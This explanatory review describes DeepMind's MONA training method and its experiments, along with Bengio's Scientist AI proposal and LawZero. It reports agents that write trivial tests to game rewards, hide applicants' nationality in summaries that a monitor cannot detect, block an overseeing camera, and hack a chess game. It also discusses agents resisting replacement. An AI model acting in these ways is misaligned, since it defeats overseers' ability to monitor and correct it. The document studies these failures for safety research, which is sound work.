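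Filan asked why MONA led to good tests. If the rater looks only at correctness, ten copies of an easy test score as well as ten varied ones, and the copies are easier to write. Lindner answered that the rater probably also favored fuller tests, although its instructions did not mention them. Even without that preference, he expected a model that started out writing varied tests to keep writing them, since nothing in training would discourage it. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result supports the claim that MONA removes the reward for choosing easy tests, but it doesn't show what would happen if the overseer could not tell easy tests from good ones.

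Google had already trained Gemini heavily on similar problems, so the researchers also had to weaken the agent to leave room for improvement. They instructed it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, ordinary training still produced the hack and MONA still avoided it, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. The gain in programming skill therefore came partly from recovering an ability that the prompt had suppressed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the instruction probably affected learning in subtle ways.

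Some agents also found a single-step hack, writing programs that checked for each test input and returned the expected output instead of solving the general problem. This happened more often with ordinary training, but MONA does not remove the incentive for it. A penalty for long programs discouraged the hack, so avoiding it depended on a conventional fix for a problem the researchers had noticed.

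### Loan decisions with a monitor

A second task tested whether an agent would base loan decisions on the applicant's nationality, which the designers wanted it to ignore. The agent read a made-up application for a $5,000 loan and summarized the relevant facts. It then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only its own summary.

The researchers built the data so that a model that ignored nationality would earn less reward. A program first marked each application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these labels. It made every applicant with a final label of "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicted the final label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it.

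A decision that matched the label earned 1 point, and any other decision lost 1 point. An agent that relied on cash flow could expect

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while an agent that used nationality could earn a full point. A second copy of Gemini monitored the summaries and deducted up to 1 point for mentioning nationality or alluding to it. The monitor saw everything the agent wrote, because the agent had no private space for reasoning.

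In five runs, agents with ordinary training came close to a perfect score, while the MONA agents reached about 0.4, the best possible score without using nationality. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 for both. From the summaries alone, both kinds of agent seemed to follow the rule.

To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the label the same. The ordinary agents' score fell sharply, while the MONA agents' score hardly changed. The ordinary agents' summaries had carried information about nationality without mentioning it, and their decisions depended on that information. This test is stronger evidence than the high scores because it changes only one fact. A developer who doesn't know what an agent is hiding could not run the same test, because they wouldn't know which fact to change.

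The hack also had to involve both steps to count as multi-step. The researchers had an untrained copy of Gemini make the decisions from the ordinary agent's summaries. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack needed little coordination between the steps. Later, the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests the agent had learned to write and read its summaries in a coordinated way. MONA prevents both versions of the hack because the reward for the decision never reinforces the summary.

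In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality in its decisions without mentioning it, so the monitor's penalty can't have caused the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues instead think that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, and that reinforcement learning improved its score in ways compatible with this habit. If they are right, a model that is reluctant to mention something and is later rewarded for using it can end up with hidden reasoning, even if nobody punishes it for open reasoning.

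This also affects the paper's argument about monitoring. In its hypothetical example, an agent trained to make a profit begins sending malicious emails, which a scanner detects. If the scanner's findings lower the agent's reward, ordinary training could teach the agent to disguise the emails. The paper predicts that MONA would not, because disguising an email doesn't look useful to the overseer. But by the paper's theorem, this holds only if the penalty comes in a later step. If the penalty is part of the immediate reward, the agent gains by avoiding it, and MONA would reinforce the disguise too.

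MONA may also have succeeded in the loan task partly because the task was simple. Filan pointed out that any summary might accidentally reveal a little about nationality, and that MONA still rewards the second step for using any such information. Lindner guessed that training had not been strong enough to pick up these traces, and was unsure whether MONA would still work under stronger training. A message with two possible values is also easier to leak by accident than a complicated plan.

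Writing the summaries also required little foresight. MONA's first step received no reward for including useful facts, only a penalty for mentioning nationality. Lindner said the team was surprised that this was enough. Each application contained about five to ten relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat most of them. If the application had been long and the summary short, someone would have had to judge which facts were useful.

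### A camera that the agent can block

The third task, based on a puzzle that Armstrong published in 2015, uses no language model. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The reward is flawed because it gives the agent 1 point for every box in the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both into the hole before the episode ends.

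Each step costs 0.01 points. Suppose the agent can push in one box in 8 steps, or block the camera and push in both boxes in 20:

- one box: 1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.92
- both boxes: 2 − 20 × 0.01 = 1.80

The second box adds 1 point and each extra step subtracts 0.01, so the hack increases the agent's reward whenever it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the hack increases the reward whenever the agent has time to complete it. The designers' own score, which the agent never sees, subtracts a point for the second box. By that score, the 20-step hack is worth −0.20.

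Only an agent that looks ahead can learn this, since a move that helps block the camera lowers the reward by 0.01 immediately and raises it many steps later. But most moves toward the hole also bring no immediate reward, so a one-step agent needs approval to make progress on the intended task.

The researchers calculated the best policy for pushing in exactly one box. The approval for a move was this policy's expected score from the resulting position, which was about 1 − 0.01 × m if the policy needed m more steps. When the policy is 8 steps from finishing, a useful move leaves 7 steps and earns an approval of 0.93, while a detour that leaves 9 steps earns 0.91. Blocking the camera gains nothing because the policy would never push in a second box, so the approval discourages this hack without an explicit rule against it.

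As expected, agents with a one-step horizon pushed in one box. When the researchers lengthened the horizon, the hack appeared first from starting positions where it took few steps, then from the others. This experiment calculated the agent's behavior exactly instead of training a neural network. The researchers then trained small networks ten times with each method. On average, the MONA networks learned the intended behavior and the ordinary networks learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data from these runs, the hacking rate was 91.5% after ordinary training and 0% after MONA, which produced the intended behavior in 99.9% of cases.

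An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries the hack. MONA affects what an agent tries, since approval leads it toward good early steps and it explores from there. To separate this from the effect of the objective, the researchers started MONA training with a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the hack and learned to push in one box, in about as many training steps as a new network needed. The researchers plotted the best of three runs and reported that the others were similar.

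This is the paper's clearest evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than just keeping the agent away from bad strategies. A developer might hope to use MONA in the same way to repair an agent that has already learned a hack. But the network in the grid was not aware that it was being trained. A more capable model could behave well only during training, as in the hidden-goal objection, and this experiment does not test that possibility.

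### How close the tests come to real agents

Farquhar and colleagues also described an experiment that did not work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it could pay. Each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach them to bid up to their limits. Both methods produced agents that bid up to their limits. The ordinary agents sometimes tried cooperating and earned more when they did, but they didn't keep doing it, probably because of problems with the learning setup. There was therefore no lasting cooperation for MONA to prevent. The three tasks in the main results are ones where ordinary training did lead to the hack, so they don't indicate how often it would in practice.

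Both language tasks have only two steps, whereas an agent that writes software or does research may take hundreds. Only the grid allowed longer plans, and the researchers could calculate perfect approval there because they already had the solution. Lindner agreed with the criticism that nobody would build a coding agent the way his team did. He described the tasks as models of particular failures, made simple enough to study.

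To address the dispute between Ngo and Shah, an experiment needs a task that the system can do and its supervisor can't. The coding task imitates this by keeping the reliable tests out of the reward. However, the rater was the same Gemini model without the instruction to program badly, so it was a better programmer than the agent it supervised. One author acknowledged this in the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, but expected that a weaker rater would also have worked, since checking a single test is easy. That is plausible for short Python problems but less obvious for a research plan, where the overseer would have to judge a step whose value depends on work not yet done.

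In the same discussion, Shah wrote that the team had tried more realistic tasks but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work with language models. He thought this had since become easier, but most of the team had moved on to other projects.

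## Where the approval comes from and what the method gives up (2025–2026)

MONA's safety argument depends on an approver who judges an action without observing its results. A developer who wants a more capable agent has a reason to relax this rule, because results are better evidence than forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

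### From forecasts to results

The grocery agent can request editing rights on Monday and use them on Sunday to delete a receipt, which adds 8 points to its score. Whether training reinforces the request depends on where the approval comes from:

| Source of the approval | Approval for requesting the rights |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how they would finish the week themselves | Low, because they have no use for the rights |
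| The overseer forecasts how useful the request will be if the agent carries on | Low, because they see no reason for a shopper to edit the folder |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, estimates the final score | High if the traders realize that the rights will raise the score |
| The overseer finishes the week, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting score | Low, unless the agent can nudge the overseer into deleting the receipt |
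| The agent finishes the week in a simulator | High if the simulator includes the folder |
| The agent finishes the real week | High, because the score rises by 8 points |

An overseer who imagines finishing the job alone approves only of steps they could follow up themselves. This is very safe, but it rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that forecasting the agent's own progress will often be better, since judging a plan is easier than devising and executing one. Their main experiments used approval based on such forecasts.

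Using a prediction market to make the forecast allows plans that only the traders understand. But traders make money by predicting the score, whether or not the agent deserves it. In the loan task, they might notice that a summary secretly reveals the applicant's nationality and bet that the agent will decide correctly. The overseer would see a high price and reward the summary without knowing why the price was high.

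Safety decreases down the table because a hack no longer has to make sense to anyone to earn approval. A trick that a person can't imagine adds nothing to the approval if it is that person's forecast, but adds its full value if the approval is a measured score. In the last row, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. A simulator helps only against hacks that rely on something the simulator leaves out. The automatic step scores for mathematics, which count how often a model's own completions reach the right answer, also depend on results, so the MONA paper rules them out.

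An overseer can spend much longer making a forecast about an action than the agent spends taking it. Because training can happen offline, the overseer could commission an entire research project to assess one step. The agent could also explain its action first, although this gives it more opportunity to talk the overseer into approving.

### When a frozen model finishes the task

One apparent compromise is to let a different model finish the task. The developer freezes this model so that training no longer changes it, lets it continue from the agent's action, and uses the final score as the approval. The agent then can't coordinate with its future self.

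This is related to an earlier method for agents that can influence their own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) combined approval with a way of collecting feedback separately from the agent's actions. They found that this gave agents the right incentives when the feedback could be corrupted in a natural class of ways. Ngo, the critic of myopic training, was a co-author.

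Farquhar and colleagues tried the compromise on the loan task. The agent wrote a summary, a frozen model accepted or rejected the loan, and the score for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned, even though training was still myopic. Changing only the applicant's nationality affected the decisions.

The agent had conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. The frozen model didn't have to learn a code, because a gloomy summary makes rejection more likely anyway. The difference in tone can be subtle. In the main experiment, the agent reported a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, leaving $355. When the researchers made the same applicant English, it wrote that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration".

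A human overseer who finished the task and used the resulting score could be just as easy to steer, so separating the approver from the agent is not enough if the approval still depends on what happens next.

### When the approver is a trained model

The approval in the grid task came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could make. In a small 2026 preprint, Heath, an independent researcher, tested imperfect approvers on the same task. In the learned version, one simple classifier estimated the probability that the agent would do the task as intended, and another estimated the probability that it would hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second, so a move with estimates of 60% and 10% earned 0.5.

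The best run with a learned approver showed no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the perfect approver. In the other 88% or so, it did neither. Heath had calibrated the classifiers in this run by adjusting their estimates to match observed frequencies.

Heath acknowledges that the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. This run lasted 1,536 steps, about 30 full-length episodes, while the original networks trained for about a million. An agent that has barely learned to push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two. Most of the results come from a single run, and the 99.9% figure comes from data DeepMind released, not from a new training run. The classifiers also needed labeled examples of the hack, although MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize it.

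Farquhar and colleagues had degraded the approval in another way, by adding random noise to the exact calculation. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. But random errors don't consistently favor any strategy, whereas a trained approver may make the same mistake every time, which an agent can learn to exploit.

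### How far ahead the agent may look

Developers can choose a horizon between MONA and ordinary training. In M-step myopia, the quantity that reinforces an action at step t is

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + … + γᴹ·r(t+M) + approval(t+M+1)

where M is the number of further steps whose rewards count, and the approval stands in for everything after them. With M at 0, only the immediate reward and the approval remain. If M covers the rest of the task, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

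Lowering the discount factor γ also shortens the horizon, but later rewards still count a little. With γ at one half, Sunday's 8 points are worth 0.125 on Monday, enough to decide between two otherwise equal actions. With M at 3 and γ at 1, Monday's training counts rewards through Thursday in full and excludes Sunday's.

Sunday's reward can still affect Monday indirectly. Suppose that, leaving approval aside, the agent loses 1 point if it obtains editing rights on Monday or 2 points if it does so on Thursday. Thursday's training includes Sunday's 8 points, so the agent learns to obtain the rights on Thursday if it doesn't have them yet. On Monday, it would therefore lose 1 point by obtaining them now or 2 by waiting until Thursday, so Monday's training reinforces obtaining them now. Farquhar and colleagues found such interactions hard to predict, but thought they were probably less dangerous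 than optimizing for the whole task.

They also couldn't prove that a shorter horizon always makes an agent less effective at earning reward. In one small decision problem, a one-step agent happens to choose the best path, worth 91 points, while a two-step agent chooses a path that looks better after two steps but ends at −91. An agent could likewise take the first steps of a long hack because those steps happen to pay off within its horizon.

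The developer also has to decide what counts as a step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. If a step were a whole week, the grocery agent could obtain the rights and delete the receipt in one step, and MONA would not prevent the hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, as long as the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it.

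Lindner told Filan that developers would have to study what harm a model could do in a given time and test how well their overseers judge work of different lengths. Better tools for overseers could allow longer steps. For an agent far more capable than people, the longest safe step may be very short, though nobody knows how short.

### Plans that no one would approve

MONA can do better than copying an expert. Suppose the approval for an action equals the score an expert would earn after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert from any starting point. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over, and it chooses the same way again at the next step.

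For example, an overseer who shops for the household might always buy small bags of rice, for a total score of −12, but still see that a household with a sack needs no more rice that week. The sack therefore scores −8 plus an approval of 0, while the first small bag scores −3 plus an approval of −9. The agent learns to buy the sack, although the overseer would not have.

If the approval instead assumes the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best policy according to the recorded reward, including any flaws in that reward. In the camera task, such an approver would favor blocking the camera, which is why the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that pushes in only one box. The theorem shows that myopic training can be as capable as ordinary training, but the approval that makes this possible can also bring back the hack.

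Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA would have made it difficult or impossible for AlphaGo to learn move 37, because the move's value surprised human players. Filan, who follows computer Go, questioned the example. In video of the match, Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time rather than treating it as foolish, and the commentators seemed to understand it fairly quickly. Filan thought that a good amateur would have rated the move poorly but that a top professional might have approved of it.

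He found better examples in the openings that Go programs introduced. Some of these moves look bad until a player has followed the next ten or so moves, because their value depends on replies that human experts had not considered. A one-step agent with a human approver would probably miss them. An agent with a ten-step horizon might find some of them, but ten steps is still short in a game of about 200 moves.

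Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a program that plays at the level of a good amateur, then measuring how far it surpasses its approver. Lindner liked the idea. He expected MONA to allow agents well beyond human ability, because he can often recognize an excellent research proposal he would not have thought of himself, though he said outcome training with a good reward might go further. The Go experiment would measure how much an approver's ability to recognize good moves it would not have found helps the agent, in a game where anyone can check who won. This is harder to measure with research proposals, because a reviewer may like a proposal that later fails.

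### Why the paper advised against using it yet

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. Those systems had limited power to do harm, and developers could still notice most reward hacking and fix it. MONA would have reduced performance somewhat to prevent problems that methods with smaller drawbacks could handle.

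Fixing hacks after they appear works only if someone notices the behavior, finds a correction that doesn't break the agent, and replaces the agent before it does serious damage. The agent must also not resist being replaced. Farquhar and colleagues expected these conditions to fail as agents became more capable, especially if models could copy themselves to other computers.

They made an exception for properties so important that even rare hidden violations would be unacceptable. They compared using a weak monitor's score as part of the reward to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. They therefore advised against full-horizon training with such a reward unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning. This advice already applied to 2025 systems.

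Lindner was more open to early use when he spoke to Filan in June 2025. MONA had lowered the recorded reward in the team's experiments but improved the work itself, and he thought it plausible that the same would happen with current agents. An agent rewarded for good first steps explores more efficiently, but collecting the approval takes a lot of resources, possibly more than the efficient exploration saves.

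### Is it only human feedback under another name?

MONA closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually rewards each of a chatbot's replies on its own. Lindner credited the underlying ideas to Christiano's approval-directed agents and earlier work on process supervision, and described his team's contribution as a specific formulation for language-model agents.

The methods differ more on long tasks, where the overseer has to estimate how useful an early step will be later. MONA can also combine the approval with an automatic reward, such as the share of tests a program passes, and optimize that reward over a few steps. It forbids approval based on observed results, whereas a company collecting human ratings may prefer to wait for those results.

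Flattery is one problem this rule can leave unsolved. A chatbot can earn a high rating by agreeing with the user, and MONA doesn't prevent this because it takes only one step. Liang and others proposed showing raters a simulation of the advice's consequences before they score it. A user who can see that a flattering recommendation leads to a bad purchase will probably rate it lower. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking, as it did with the frozen model. They would rather keep forecasts and use other tools against single-step hacks, such as AI assistance for the overseer.

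Developers have also rewarded individual steps without making training myopic. Lindner said that by 2025 "process supervision" of reasoning models usually meant scoring each step but still optimizing the sum of the scores. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments were trained this way and learned the hacks. Lindner wanted to see MONA tested on reasoning models, whose written reasoning might come to contain hidden information for the same reason the loan summaries did.

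### Ngo's objections after MONA

Ngo argued in 2020 that a supervisor who can train a competitive myopic agent has to predict the results of its actions, and so may fall for the same manipulation as a supervisor who observes them. The MONA paper partly confirms this. At the bottom of its list of approval sources, where approval comes from real outcomes, myopic and ordinary training are identical. The paper's reply depends on the cases near the top, where the overseer foresees enough to recognize good work but doesn't reward tricks it can't foresee.

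Filan said this reply fails when the overseer can tell that an action will raise the score but not that the method is bad, as in his story of the chemical that makes the overseer woozy. An overseer has no reason to reward the action without seeing that it will raise the score, and will reject it if they understand the whole trick. Lindner thought cases of such partial understanding were rare.

Delegation could make them more common. An agent might set up a company or write a program to pursue a goal that the overseer likes, and the overseer can reasonably predict that it will succeed without knowing how. For instance, the grocery agent could hire a shopping service and pay it according to the total recorded in the folder. The overseer approves because the bill should fall, but the service deletes the receipts. Lindner replied that such an overseer is approving an outcome in advance, which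 designers have to avoid, but he had no general method for avoiding it.

People delegate work all the time, and an overseer who refused to approve delegation would give up much of what a capable agent could do. Restricting the agent to understandable plans therefore rules out useful work in ordinary business as well as brilliant moves at Go.

Ngo also doubted that reward during training would teach an agent to tamper. Breaking into the training software is difficult, so he thought an agent would succeed only if it already intended to, and that myopic training would do little about that intention. The MONA experiments partly answer this objection, because ordinary training taught language models to write useless tests and hide nationality in summaries, and the models needed no prior plan to cheat. But these hacks are much easier to find by accident than a way into the training software, so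 the experiments don't address Ngo's original example.

Filan distinguished bad behavior that training rewards from bad behavior that a model brings to training, and Lindner said MONA mainly addresses the first. MONA may still help indirectly with the second, because it doesn't reward an agent for passing its later self information that a monitor can't read, and an unwanted goal is easier to detect if the agent's notes hide nothing. But if the agent already has such a goal and a reason to conceal it, it may learn from the overseer's approval only which actions look acceptable.

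## Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic Scientist AI (2025)

MONA limits what training can reinforce but does little about goals a model already has. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer deep learning, wanted to avoid building an agent in the first place. In February 2025, after warning about agents trained by reward, he and colleagues proposed a research plan for what they called a Scientist AI. It would look for explanations of what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. People or other software would decide what to do with the estimate.

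### Three parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome is conscious but paralyzed, so they have none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

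Under Bengio's proposal, a system is goal-directed if it favors one outcome over another when nothing in the evidence calls for it. A spam filter trained to match past examples as closely as possible has no goal by this definition, because the examples alone determine its estimates. If engineers count each missed spam message twice during training, the filter leans toward calling messages spam, which is a preference. A language model fresh from pre-training has no goal either, but feedback from raters can give it one, and so can a prompt that asks it to write as someone with a goal.

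Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act in the world, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Limiting intelligence could work for a program that only diagnoses one disease, but it would give up the general knowledge that makes advanced AI useful. They therefore keep the intelligence and restrict both of the other properties, in case one restriction fails. The Scientist AI can only give probabilities, and its designers try to train it to have no preference about what happens next.

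A Scientist AI would also remember nothing between questions and would give the same answer whenever it received the same question. An agent, by contrast, has to keep track of its goal and situation to carry out a long plan.

### Theories first, then answers

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories, which are sets of causes and effects that could explain the data. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. If D is the data and L is the length of a theory T in bits, the weight of the theory is

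P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L) · P(D | T)

The first factor favors short theories, since each extra bit halves the starting weight. The second favors theories that made the data likely. For a question X, the probability of an answer Y is then

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

where the sum runs over all the theories.

The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a claim is true, whereas a language model estimates how likely people are to write a particular string of words. It would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that someone wrote it, and judge separately whether the claim is true.

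Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because the rules of a system are often much shorter to describe than their consequences. The nine rules of Go fit on a page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network. A program that knows the rules can play any number of practice games. Similarly, a world model could generate examples to train the inference machine, including dangerous situations that rarely occur in real data. Go is a favorable example because programmers already know its rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system must learn the rules itself.

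Nobody can compute the full average. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but estimating how likely it is that rain made the grass wet requires considering snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. The plan is therefore to train neural networks to approximate the answer. One proposed method, the generative flow network (GFlowNet), trains a network to produce candidates in proportion to their scores, so it should propose a theory that scores 6 twice as often as one that scores 3. Training the network only to maximize the score could make it settle on the first theory and drop the second.

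With more computing power, the approximation should come closer to the correct average. Bengio and colleagues consider this an important advantage over reward training, where more computing power also helps a system find ways to earn reward without doing what was intended.

### Two theories that disagree about harm

Averaging affects safety when the evidence fits several theories. Suppose an AI agent that manages a town's water proposes switching to a new well. Theory A holds that the well draws on a separate underground source, which gives a 0.1% chance of contamination. Theory B holds that heavy rain connects it to a polluted source, which gives a 30% chance. All the tests so far took place in dry weather, and both theories fit them equally well. If the theories are also equally long, each has a weight of one half, and the probability of harm is

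0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.15

A check that blocks anything above 1% would stop the switch. Ordinary training doesn't favor either theory over the other, so a model might assign all its probability to A and report 0.1%. The town would then be safe only if the model happened to end up with B instead.

The result also depends on the length of the theories. In the following table, B still fits the data as well as A but takes more bits to describe:

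| Extra length of theory B | Weight of theory B | Averaged probability of harm | Probability from the best theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% | 15% | 0.1% or 30% |
| 3 bits | 11% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.1% |

If theory B takes three extra bits to describe, averaging over theories still blocks the switch, but using only the best theory allows it. If B takes ten extra bits, both methods allow it. The number of extra bits depends on the language the system uses to describe theories, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

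Averaging also can't help if the world model never generates theory B. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Unless the searcher visits every spot, a mountain may remain undiscovered. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as a starting point, so that it at least doesn't overlook an explanation that people have already proposed.

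Limited computing power can distort the weights as well. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but solving them takes too much computation, so the system would rely on the simpler approximations of chemistry. This is often sensible, and scientists do the same. But a correct theory of some danger could also lose weight because its predictions are hard to calculate.

### Keeping hidden goals out

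The influence objection applies if a predictor can choose between answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore want every question to have a single correct probability, determined by the data and the preference for short theories. They would train the predictor on a fixed collection of data and never score an answer by what happened after people read it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) centers a formal argument on this condition.

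A question with an impossible premise has no single correct answer. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X, so if X is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero and training would accept any answer. A hidden agent inside the system could use that freedom to influence people. Bengio and colleagues would reject questions with contradictory premises, and would also reject questions with extremely unlikely premises when harm could result. This would rule out some of the prompts about improbable disasters that Hubinger and colleagues considered.

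Some forecasts can affect the outcome they predict. For these, the plan is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, as a counterfactual oracle does. A second copy of the system then assesses whether releasing the answer would do harm, for example by making a bank run more likely.

The hidden-goal objection also concerns theories that explain the data but contain an agenda. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agenda makes a theory longer, which lowers its starting weight. Ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024, and elaborate plans would need many more. The argument is weaker for the neural network that approximates the average, because the length penalty applies only to theories. They argue that planning a takeover would use computing capacity the network needs for accurate predictions. A larger network would approximate the average better but also have more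 spare capacity, so this protection would weaken. They write that the problem needs more research.

### Helping scientists and designing safer AI

The first intended use is to help scientists choose experiments. An experiment is worth running if the competing theories predict different results. Its expected information gain is the uncertainty about the theories beforehand minus the average uncertainty afterward. For the well, with two equally likely theories, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Another test in dry weather gains nothing, because both theories predict the same result. The engineers could instead put harmless dye in the polluted source. If the dye has a 90% chance of reaching the well under theory B and no chance under theory A, the expected gain is about 0.76 bits.

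Listing every possible experiment is impractical, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a generator to suggest informative ones. Another copy of the Scientist AI would reject any that looked dangerous or unethical, and people would carry out the rest. A generator that favors informative experiments has a preference by the paper's own definition. Bengio and colleagues recognize the related danger that a system might look for ways to tamper with its sources of information, and they suggest excluding such options from what it may consider.

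Bengio and his coauthors would also use the Scientist AI to study whether anyone can safely build a superintelligent agent. An untrusted agent asked to help with this research might put hidden weaknesses into the code, but they think people could trust a system without goals. They want a safe agent for defense, because someone else may build a dangerous one despite laws and treaties. Bengio also describes safe agents as a later aim in *Introducing LawZero*, the launch statement for his new organization.

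### From a probability of harm to a decision

The Scientist AI's third use is as a guardrail for agents that other developers build. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action, refers the decision to a person, or hands control to a simpler system with tighter limits.

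The guardrail also has to interpret the safety rules. Suppose the grocery agent proposes to delete a receipt it has labeled a duplicate, and a rule forbids tampering with the accounts. The rule could forbid every deletion or only those that change the total. Under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the guardrail would consider all plausible readings and could reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. This is stricter than averaging across the readings, which can let many harmless readings outweigh an unlikely but serious one.

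Because a guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm may be wrong, Bengio et al. suggest calculating a confidence interval and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. For example, a guardrail with a 1% limit might compare that limit with the top of the interval. An estimate of 0.5% would pass if the interval ran from 0.4% to 0.6%, but not if it ran from 0.1% to 4%.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a version that checks the predictor's own answers. In one example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance of success, which isn't shown to the user. It then estimates the probability of harm if the user sees that number and if the user gets no answer. Releasing the number has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the software around the predictor returns "no prediction". The comparison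 is needed because some harms are likely whatever the system does. If a flood already has a 20% chance of killing someone, the system shouldn't withhold a warning merely because people may still die after reading it.

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), shows what a guarantee would require. If one of the theories is true, the data it produces are unlikely to count heavily against it. The probability that its weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its starting weight P₀ is at most δ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is never more than

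max over theories of [weight × predicted probability of harm] / (δ · P₀)

This holds without knowing which theory is true, but it is very cautious. Suppose the true theory started with a weight of 1% and the designers want to be 95% sure that the probability of harm is below 1%. Every theory's weight multiplied by its predicted probability of harm must then stay below 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in a million. A theory that predicts harm with certainty could block an action with a weight of only 6 in a million. A practical guardrail would probably use a looser rule and lose the guarantee.

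A risk threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of harm, a guardrail set at 0.1% allows them all, although the chance that at least one does harm is about 63%. Designers would also have to limit risk over longer periods.

A guardrail that treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm has a preference by the paper's definition, but that preference is in the threshold, which people can read and change. The predictor only estimates the risk. Bengio and colleagues add that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent could find harmful actions that look safe. Their short-term plan therefore starts from an existing language model and trains it to write short explanations of how an action could go wrong. This version would be available sooner, but it would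 inherit the habits the model learned by imitating people.

### LawZero and its results so far

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero on June 3, 2025, to build the system. Its name refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm humanity. Bengio said he created LawZero in response to evidence of AI models deceiving people and trying to preserve themselves. His examples included a model that hacked the computer to win a chess game it was losing.

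TIME reported at the launch that LawZero had raised nearly $30 million from backers including Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the figure at $40 million, probably in Canadian dollars, which would be about the same amount. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that the organization had about 40 employees by July 2026. Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models, but it had not settled on a final product.

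In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's at 100 million euros. LawZero (2026) said the money would pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero has said it chose a nonprofit structure to protect itself from market and government pressure. But the two governments have now promised far more than its first donors gave.

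The design has also changed. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a separate estimator judges how likely they are to be true. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided they do not distort the estimator's judgments. The paper describes the work as underway.

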